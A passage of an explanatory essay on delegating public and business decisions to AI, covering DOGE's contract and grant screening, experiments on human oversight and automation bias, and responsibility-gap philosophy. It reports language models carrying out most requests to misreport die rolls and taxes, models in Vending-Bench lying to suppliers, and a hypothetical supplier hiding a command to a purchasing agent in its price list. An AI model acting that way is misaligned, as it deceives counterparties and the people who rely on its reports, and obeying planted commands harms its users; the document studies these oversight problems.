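The best-documented case of a model shaping public spending concerns the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. In early 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, developed an AI tool to find contracts that the department could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or medicine, wrote the code. Brandon Roberts, Vernal Coleman and Eric Umansky of ProPublica obtained it and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025).

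The program sent only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages, to an OpenAI model and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The details of a contract often come after those pages. The model also had to state each contract's value. It valued more than a thousand contracts at 34 million dollars each, when some were worth as little as 35,000 dollars.

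The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output. The department replied that its staff had reviewed the contracts before it cancelled any.

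By that account, the model was at level two, and most of the contracts it marked may have survived. ProPublica could not establish how much the mark influenced each cancellation. But officials had to defend the contracts on the list, while contracts that should have been cancelled but weren't on it received less attention. A better model would have read the values correctly, but it would not have changed the 10,000-character cut-off or how a necessary contract was defined, both of which were up to Lavingia.

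DOGE staff used ChatGPT in a similar way at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds museums, archives and scholarship. Court documents described by The New York Times in *When DOGE Unleashed ChatGPT on the Humanities* (2026) show that they entered short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. They told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. The projects it flagged included replacing a museum's heating and ventilation system. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants that spring.

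A reason of 120 characters, or about 20 words, gives the official almost nothing to check and the museum almost nothing to dispute. A firm that treated its suppliers this way might lose some good ones, but a museum may have no other funder for the same work.

### States that plan to delegate more

Some governments want models to do more than advise. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that agents would run half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years, according to the state news agency WAM. That figure is hard to interpret, like the share of AI uses in the British finance survey, because government operations vary so much in importance. Agents could renew thousands of driving licences without awarding any port concessions, though both are government operations. Ordinary software has for years issued permits like driving licences where the rules leave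 no discretion, and a language model mainly adds the ability to deal with an unclear letter or an unusual document.

Kazakhstan has given an AI system a part in more consequential decisions. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the state's stakes in railways, oil and uranium, gave a system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board, The Astana Times reported. People still hold the majority, so SKAI cannot carry a decision alone. But its vote can break a tie, and unsure directors may follow a system that seems to draw on every document since the fund began. A human director who votes for a disastrous investment can lose their post and reputation, but holding someone responsible for SKAI's vote would require tracing who chose its instructions and data.

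### Why national decisions are harder to delegate

The furniture maker's owner can tell a purchasing agent what to aim for, and the other owners will usually agree that the firm should make money. Citizens agree less about what a state should aim for. Whoever wrote the instructions for the veterans' contracts had to decide what counted as necessary care, and whoever wrote the question about grants had to decide how loose a connection to diversity was enough. Legislators normally debate such matters in public, but in both cases a few people settled them in a paragraph written for a model, and the public learned the wording only through journalists or a lawsuit. Publishing the instructions before using them would take little effort and give people time to object.

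A government also can't learn of its mistakes from lost sales, as a firm can. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic and no language model, calculated welfare debts from averaged yearly income, although many recipients' earnings changed from week to week. It ran for about four years, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay 721 million Australian dollars on 470,000 debts. Income from wrong debts looked like savings in the budget, so the government's accounts did not reveal the error. Governments have to rely on courts, auditors and complaints to find such mistakes, and these are slower than lost sales.

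The number of decisions also matters. The kitchen firm needed about 225 orders in a row without an error before it could let its model work unchecked. A central bank that makes eight rate decisions a year would need 28 years to collect as many, and it could rarely say for certain which ones had been errors. National budgets come only once a year. But a state awards thousands of procurement contracts, many of them for similar goods, and can compare prices and deliveries afterwards. That makes procurement a sensible choice for Albania, though it would be safer to begin with small purchases such as office paper than with motorways.

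The last difference is that voters must be able to remove whoever makes a government's decisions. An owner who distrusts an agent can switch it off, but citizens can only vote out the politicians who use it, and for that they need to know that a model was involved and what it did. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in a newspaper interview that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT". Swedes voted for the parliament that chose Kristersson, and he remains answerable for any advice he follows, whether it comes from a model or a person. The objection is stronger when thousands of officials consult the same few models, because a change of government would replace the ministers while the same models stayed in use.

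A new government may also find a model hard to remove. If one company's system holds every bidder's files and drafts every tender, switching it off could stop public purchasing for months. Brojka therefore recommends avoiding dependence on a single supplier. The paper also calls for each office to keep an up-to-date record of where it uses AI, what part AI plays, who works with it and how the office checks its accuracy. An Albanian company that loses a tender could use this record to find the official who has to explain the score.

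## Experiments on people who supervise or instruct a model

An Albanian official who has to explain a bidder's score, or a buyer who has to release a plywood order, can correct a model's mistake only after noticing it. Researchers have tested how often people notice, mostly by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as a buyer does by releasing the order for 4,000 sheets. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag, such as a workshop running out of glue when the model warned only about plywood. Psychologists call the opposite mistake,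 rejecting good advice, algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people often avoid a program after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than they do.

Small differences in effort affect automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Buyers are therefore more likely to let errors through if a purchasing system releases an order with one click but requires a written reason to refuse it.

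### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.23 is a difference of 2.3 points.

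People with an AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (possibly chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

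The last two rows matter most for the question of control. In one set of tests that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged the reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to follow it every time. With birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a person's veto will become less useful as models become better than people at a task, which is also when firms will most want to delegate it.

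In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. The results therefore mainly concern the second level of delegation, where the model recommends, and provide much less evidence about supervising an agent that acts by itself. Most of the systems also predated ChatGPT.

An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. But the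 results of the two analyses are close, despite different methods and mostly different studies.

Given these averages, a firm can't assume that adding a person makes decisions more accurate. It may still have reason to keep the person, because it may not know in advance whether the person or the model is better, and it may want someone who can explain the decision.

### An exception in stock ordering

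People contributed more in an experiment with a task similar to the furniture maker's purchasing. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants managed a product's stock in a classroom game based on real sales data. Each played three rounds, with the work divided differently in each.

| Who decided the orders | Average profit score |
|---|---|
| A standard formula alone | 0.376 |
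| A language model that saw the formula's answer | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the formula's answer | 0.466 |
| A person who saw the model's order and its reasons | 0.534 |
| The model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision earned more than the model did alone. They were especially useful when the model failed to detect that a delivery was lost. Baek and colleagues also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone.

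In the last row, the model placed every order and the person could only occasionally advise it on strategy, which resembles supervision, the fourth level of delegation. The score was no better than the model's alone, a less encouraging result for firms that hope to save their managers' time. A supervisor who could cancel individual orders might have done better, since spotting a lost delivery helps only if the supervisor can act on it.

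### The recruiters and the better AI

Another experiment tested Athey and colleagues' prediction that people try less hard when their AI is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job. They had to pick the candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and only the other 32 counted.

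| Recruiter's AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

This experiment is weak evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point gap between recruiters with the weaker AI and those with the better one could easily be chance. The gap was clearer, though still borderline, on a second measure that also counted how confident the recruiters were. The evidence for a difference in time spent is much stronger. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them work less.

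The recruiters also rejected a lot of good advice. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. So in every 100 applications, the recruiters overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Those with the perfect AI were told that it was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they went against it about 15% of the time. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable where somebody can measure the AI's accuracy, as Dell'Acqua could, but a firm that hires programmers rarely learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

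Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions said the better AI performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the quality.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people catch an AI's mistakes more reliably when they know what kind to look for. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports their experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had played job seekers by adding up numbers, or borrowers by deciding how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if a chosen applicant had solved more sums or repaid more. Some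 had advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. Others had advice from a version that ignored both. The instructions warned the first group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally often, so their oversight did not remove the bias. The fairer AI reduced discrimination against women but not discrimination by nationality. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode fair advice to favour them. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the European Commission, warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

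This experiment used older prediction programs rather than language models, but people may be just as willing to follow a biased language model. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people chose a racially biased AI's preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates.

### Finished work that looks right

An agent hands over finished work instead of advice, and faults in finished work can be harder to see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. If a customer paid 50 euros and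 got 50 back, the program would show a balance of 50 instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required test, but many of them reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, a participant's own test exposed the fault and the participant did not recognise it.

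These results are a problem for accountability as well as accuracy, because most participants could truthfully tell an auditor that they had checked the work. The time they took would be more informative, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A catch rate of 28 in 71, or 39%, is well below the 60% assumed for the kitchen firm. At 39%, the firm's reviews would pay for themselves only if the model got more than about 2% of orders wrong, compared with 1.33% at a 60% catch rate. The actual catch rate will depend on the work. In the experiment, it ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refunds.

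### The person who gives the orders

People can also use a model to do something dishonest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the simplest, participants privately rolled a die ten times and, for each roll, earned the number of cents they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

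Some participants reported their rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them. The instructions took one of three forms. Participants could write a rule for each number, such as "if I roll a 2, report a 2". They could choose a set of example reports, some honest and some not, for the machine to learn from. Or they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

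| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Through a machine, with example data | About 50% |
| Through a machine, with a goal on a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid telling the machine how to cheat. People who turn a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine, so they don't have to admit to lying as they would if they wrote "if I roll a 2, report a 6". The dial also had five settings between its two ends, which may have tempted people to compromise. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of the share of honest people, and in a second experiment where participants could choose whether to delegate.

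Setting the dial is similar to how many firms would instruct an agent. The models in Vending-Bench were told to earn as much as possible, and several lied to suppliers. An owner who gives such an order may not want the model to lie, but will profit from the lies and can later deny having asked for them.

In another experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules, and such requests were no more common when the instructions were for a machine. In a task about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%. The experiments therefore show that people are more dishonest through a machine than when acting themselves, but they give much less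 reason to think that people are more dishonest through a machine than through an employee.

Human agents and models differed far more in whether they obeyed. The humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though obeying paid more. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Some clerks refuse to falsify an invoice, so a firm that replaces a clerk with a model may lose an unplanned safeguard.

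Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings and found that an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the user's instructions, helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such a specific ban is hard to apply in a business because the deployer would have to foresee every way of cheating. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But when participants could choose an agent by its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones. If customers do the same, developers of honest agents could lose business to less scrupulous rivals.

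### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on research on human supervisors, Green argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to its human reviewer, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did when journalists questioned its cancelled contracts. The reviewer may get the blame for a system that someone else chose.

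An agency's confidence in human review could leave the public worse off, even if the reviewer catches some of the errors. Suppose the agency can buy a program that gets 2% of 1,000 cases wrong, or a cheaper one that gets 5% wrong, and it chooses the cheaper one because an official will review every case. If the official catches 39% of the errors, about 30 wrong decisions remain, compared with 20 from the better program without any review.

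Green proposed requiring institutions to justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, similarly proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm.

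The experiments support Green's doubts about supervisors, but they do not show that review is useless. People with AI usually do better than people alone, and Baek and colleagues' participants improved on the model. Green's proposal would take time, which is easier to justify for a welfare system than for an office that is ordering paper. Other researchers and regulators have looked for ways to make supervisors better at the job.

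### Ways to improve supervision

Having the AI explain itself has had mixed results. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. For example, a buyer can check a supplier's price in seconds if the model links to the price list, while three paragraphs on why the supplier is a good choice are more persuasive but harder to check.

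Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this helps, but it does not solve the whole problem. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants screened job candidates on their own and then saw advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They knew they had one piece of information about each candidate that the model lacked. Those who saw the model's reasoning trusted it more and made less use of that information. Deciding first also requires the person to do the whole job. A firm could reserve this step for large orders and ask a second person to look at any disagreement with the AI.

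Dividing the work between a person and a model may be more promising than having both make the same decision. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. For example, a model could forecast how much plywood the workshop will need while the buyer decides which suppliers to trust. But this is only a pattern across studies, and the tasks that people divided may already have been easier to share.

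Checking a random sample takes less work than checking everything, and it leaves time to do each check properly. But it mainly measures errors instead of preventing them. If 20 of the kitchen firm's 1,000 monthly orders are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain one wrong order on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. Checking samples also doesn't keep reviewers alert unless they find errors. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that one visible mistake will not keep a reviewer careful for long.

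To use their right to stop an agent, people also have to notice that something is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily spotted faults when an automatic check failed. A stop button should therefore be more useful with software that makes hidden faults visible, for instance by holding any order more than twice the usual size. The recruiters, bankers and programmers judged finished recommendations or finished work, so their results provide little evidence about how quickly people would stop an agent mid-task.

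Supervisors also need suitable working conditions. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, recommends giving them enough time and training and not using them as scapegoats when a system fails. These conditions are sensible for any of the other remedies too. For example, a buyer who has to release 300 orders in a morning has little time to read a better explanation of each one.

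### From the laboratory to the office

Real supervisors have more at stake than the participants did. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to 20 dollars, and a participant who cheated on every die roll gained about 25 cents. A purchasing manager who approves a ruinous order may lose their job, and one who hides a loss may keep a large bonus. Higher stakes could therefore make reviewers more careful and some managers more dishonest.

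Most participants worked with the AI for about an hour, while an employee may work with the same model for years. Practice can help. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. But an employee who has released thousands of correct orders may stop checking them, and a software update can suddenly change how the model behaves.

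The experiments differ most from office work in how often something goes wrong. Four of the six programming tasks contained a fault, whereas the kitchen firm's reviewer would find a fault in one order in 50, or one in 100 with a better model. The recruiters needed about 20 seconds for each application. At that speed, a reviewer with 1,000 decisions a day would work for more than five and a half hours without a break and would have to stay equally alert throughout.

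## Philosophical arguments on whether delegation leaves nobody responsible

A reviewer who has to check 1,000 decisions a day will miss some errors, and blaming that person for each one would be harsh. The firm's owner never saw the decisions, and the model's developer has probably never heard of the firm. Some philosophers conclude that when a machine causes harm in this way, nobody deserves the blame.

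### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack that control and foresight over some of what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
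4. For some of the harm that such machines cause, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias argued mainly for the second premise and largely assumed the third. Robert Sparrow defended the third in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons. He argued that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish them, and that nobody can make a machine suffer.

Matthias explained that the manufacturer of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the operating manual, which sets out what the product will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can list everything that a machine will do if it keeps learning after delivery. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and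 the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

### Testing the premises on a supply contract

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has bought plywood for a year without trouble. It then signs a three-year contract for 1,000 sheets a month at 30 euros each, although the workshop uses only 400. The surplus costs 18,000 euros a month, the firm goes bankrupt, and its 25 employees lose their jobs. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on why the model signed.

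| Why the model signed | Who could have foreseen and prevented it | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|---|
| The owner told it to get the lowest price per sheet and set no limit on quantity | The owner | The owner |
| The supplier hid a command to the model in its price list | The supplier, and the owner if someone had warned of such tricks | The supplier, perhaps also the owner |
| An update made the model misread quantities, and the developer had skipped its usual tests | The developer | The developer |
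| A very rare error got past careful tests and sensible limits | Nobody | Possibly nobody |

The first premise is hard to reject, but it leaves open how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. The owner in the first row did not foresee this particular contract. But anyone who buys timber knows about quantity discounts, so an oversized order was likely sooner or later. We blame drunk drivers even though they cannot know whom they will hit. Matthias rejected statistical answers of this kind. He wrote that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against an error, and so does not help to assign responsibility. That conclusion seems hasty, because a known error rate gives the owner a good reason to limit all orders, even if the owner cannot predict which one will go wrong.

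The second premise is true of the model's messages but much less true of the contracts the firm signs. The owner cannot predict the model's next message, but can set the software to refuse any contract longer than three months. Matthias thought people could not supervise a machine that is faster or better informed than they are, such as software that directs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. A plywood contract, however, can wait until Monday for a person to review it. Most language models, unlike the lift software, also do not keep learning while in use. The model stays the same until its developer updates it, although an agent's notes can change how it acts. A firm can therefore learn more from testing the model before use than it could from testing the lift software.

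Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but added that there may have been no safer kind to sell. He thought society could not do without learning machines. The furniture maker could manage without one, because a person bought its plywood until last year and a fixed restocking rule could buy most of it now.

As for the third premise, a model can apologise for the contract and explain why it signed, but it has no savings or career to lose. The developer can retrain it to sign fewer such contracts, which is part of what blame achieves with people, but the employees would still have nobody who regretted what had happened to them.

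The last row does leave a narrow gap in responsibility. A careful human buyer can also make a mistake that is nobody's fault. But a human who signed for 1,000 sheets without looking up how many the workshop uses would be careless and deserve blame. If a carefully tested model does the same thing, there may be no careless person to blame.

### Replies that deny the gap or welcome it

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides the writers who replied to Matthias into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who consider them a serious problem. Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that moral responsibility is a flexible process that people can extend to new technology.

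A simpler reason to doubt that delegation leaves nobody responsible is that somebody chose to use the machine. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out that when an agent deletes a company's live system, a person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They think that calling the agent "autonomous" hides those choices. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step, whereas Kant used the term for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. But Medsker and Virmani go too far in treating every apparent decision by a machine as the product of objectives and limits that people chose. The furniture maker's owner, for example, chose the objective of low prices but did not choose the figure of 1,000 sheets a month.

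Deploying a model is also blameworthy only if the choice was careless or worse. An owner who tested the agent for months and capped its orders took a reasonable risk, much as a firm does when it hires a buyer with good references. This reply therefore deals with the first three rows of the table but not the fourth. The owner in the fourth row may not deserve blame but still owes the employees an explanation.

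Contrary to Matthias, Kiener (2025) argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. The second row of the table is a mild example. On this view the difficulty is practical, since the employees have several people to confront and each can blame the others.

Peter Königs (2022) asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when one arises and why it would matter. They might answer that people will be careless if nobody gets the blame. This worry applies more to managers and officials who risk other people's money than to an owner who stands to lose the business and so already has a strong reason to be careful.

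In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and making them is a heavy burden. A manager who must close one of two equally good workshops might feel relieved if a machine chose. But this would be worse for the staff of the closed workshop, who would probably want to hear the reasons from someone who had weighed them. The manager's discomfort is also useful, because people who dread such a choice look harder for a way to avoid it.

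### Keeping meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to close the responsibility gap through system design. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people and rules around the machine, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation. If the workshop needs less plywood, the agent should buy less. If a contract could bankrupt the firm, the agent should count the employees' jobs as a reason not to sign, provided the owner would. An agent that pursues only the lowest price per sheet fails this condition.

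The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The purchasing director would meet the condition after studying the test results, setting the limits and accepting the role. Many firms probably fail it, since nearly half of those in the Bank of England's survey only partly understood the AI they used.

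Neither condition requires a person to approve each order, so an agent that buys printer paper by itself may be under meaningful control. Approval alone is also not enough, since a buyer who releases 300 unread orders in a morning is not exercising meaningful control. This is the most useful part of the account for economic decisions, because it shifts attention from whether a person approved each order to how the limits are designed.

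Tracking is hard to verify, however. An agent that behaved well in a year of ordinary purchases may still respond badly to an unfamiliar kind of offer. The people whose reasons matter may also disagree, as when the owner wants cheap plywood and the employees want a secure firm. A firm could claim to meet the tracing condition by appointing someone with the right training and title but no power over the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would be unlikely to accept this as control, since the system would still have to satisfy the tracking condition, but an outsider who sees only the organisation chart could not tell that control was missing.

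### Blaming the organisation

Another way to close the gap is to blame the firm itself. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the reasons for and against, and controls what it does. They deny that a group's decision is always the sum of its members' views. Suppose three directors will sign a supply contract only if the price is fair and the supplier is reliable.

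| | Is the price fair? | Is the supplier reliable? | Should the firm sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each reason and follows the results, it signs a contract that two of the three directors would have refused. If the contract ruins the firm, neither of those two is an obvious person to blame. But blaming the firm makes sense, because it adopted the voting procedure and could have adopted another.

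The same reasoning applies to a language model. Perhaps no employee knew enough to foresee the plywood contract, but the buyer knew what the workshop used, the finance office knew how much the firm could lose, and the technical staff knew that the agent could sign without a limit. A firm that could have put these facts together had the foresight that each person lacked. In a 2021 article, List extended the comparison and suggested that AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents, as companies do. Until then, List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone had agreed in advance to accept liability.

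Blaming the firm has drawbacks. Its owners and staff bear most of any penalty, including staff who had warned against the agent. Managers may also find it convenient to say that "the company" made the mistake. In the plywood case the firm is bankrupt, so the 25 employees would be blaming an organisation that can no longer apologise or change its procedures. Blaming the firm therefore works best alongside blaming the people who were careless.

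### When blame lands on the nearest person

Even when nobody is responsible in theory, people usually find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that they often pick the human closest to the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. Elish called the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its builders. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. All 228 people on board died, and much of the public criticism concerned the pilots' errors.

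A buyer who supervises a purchasing agent is in a similar position. After the bankruptcy, an investigator would find that the contract had been in the log for two days and that the buyer could have cancelled it. The investigator might not ask how many other entries the buyer had to read. A stop button can therefore make the buyer look guilty without making the firm much safer. Medsker and Virmani also point to workers whom the public seldom notices, such as data annotators and junior operators on short contracts. These workers make the corrections that keep a supposedly autonomous system reliable, and they may be blamed when it fails.

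Workers describe a related problem even when nothing has gone wrong. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who regularly used AI at work. The six doctors used AI as an assistant, and they still made the decisions and had to defend them. The five bank employees had to explain loan approvals and refusals to customers, although software had made those decisions. The five workers in management and scheduling treated the AI's recommendation as the default, and one recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

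The bank employees had the least authority over the decisions they had to defend. One described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the employee could only apologize to the second. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem, and they had little means of entering such circumstances into the system. Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority. The employees wanted to know which changes would turn a refusal into an approval, because customers asked them.

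The study's 16 interviews are too few to show how common the problem is. Nearly all the workers in each role came from the same field, so some of the differences between roles may be differences between banks and hospitals. The underwriting software was not a language model, but a bank that replaced it with one would leave its employees in the same position unless the model gave true reasons that they could check. A larger body of fieldwork reached similar conclusions. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that firms expected workers to justify AI decisions they had not made. Where workers could not keep learning from the people they spoke to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

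Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes an "accountability sink" as an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that breaks the link between those who make a decision and those it affects. A passenger whose airline has cancelled a flight can shout at the employee at the desk, who cannot change the policy or pass the complaint on to whoever wrote it. This is worse for an organisation than unfair blame alone, because the organisation also loses the information it would need to correct the mistake. The bank employees who knew about the insurance bankruptcies had that kind of information.

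### Responsibility across a chain of agents

It is harder to tell who is responsible when several agents share a task. SmarterArticles describes a paper in the journal *Digital Society* on a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's work. In the plywood case, one company's agent might plan the purchase, a second company's agent might read the suppliers' offers, a third might negotiate, and ordinary software might sign the agreement. Each developer could truthfully say that its own part had worked as described and that another part had supplied the wrong quantity.

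Adding people to a chain of decisions does not necessarily reduce the blame each one deserves. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each deserves full blame. But they know what they are doing, while each developer in the chain made a small contribution that was reasonable by itself. Much of the responsibility still stays with the deployer, however long the chain is, because that person chose the parts, connected the agents, and could have tested them together and added a limit at the end.

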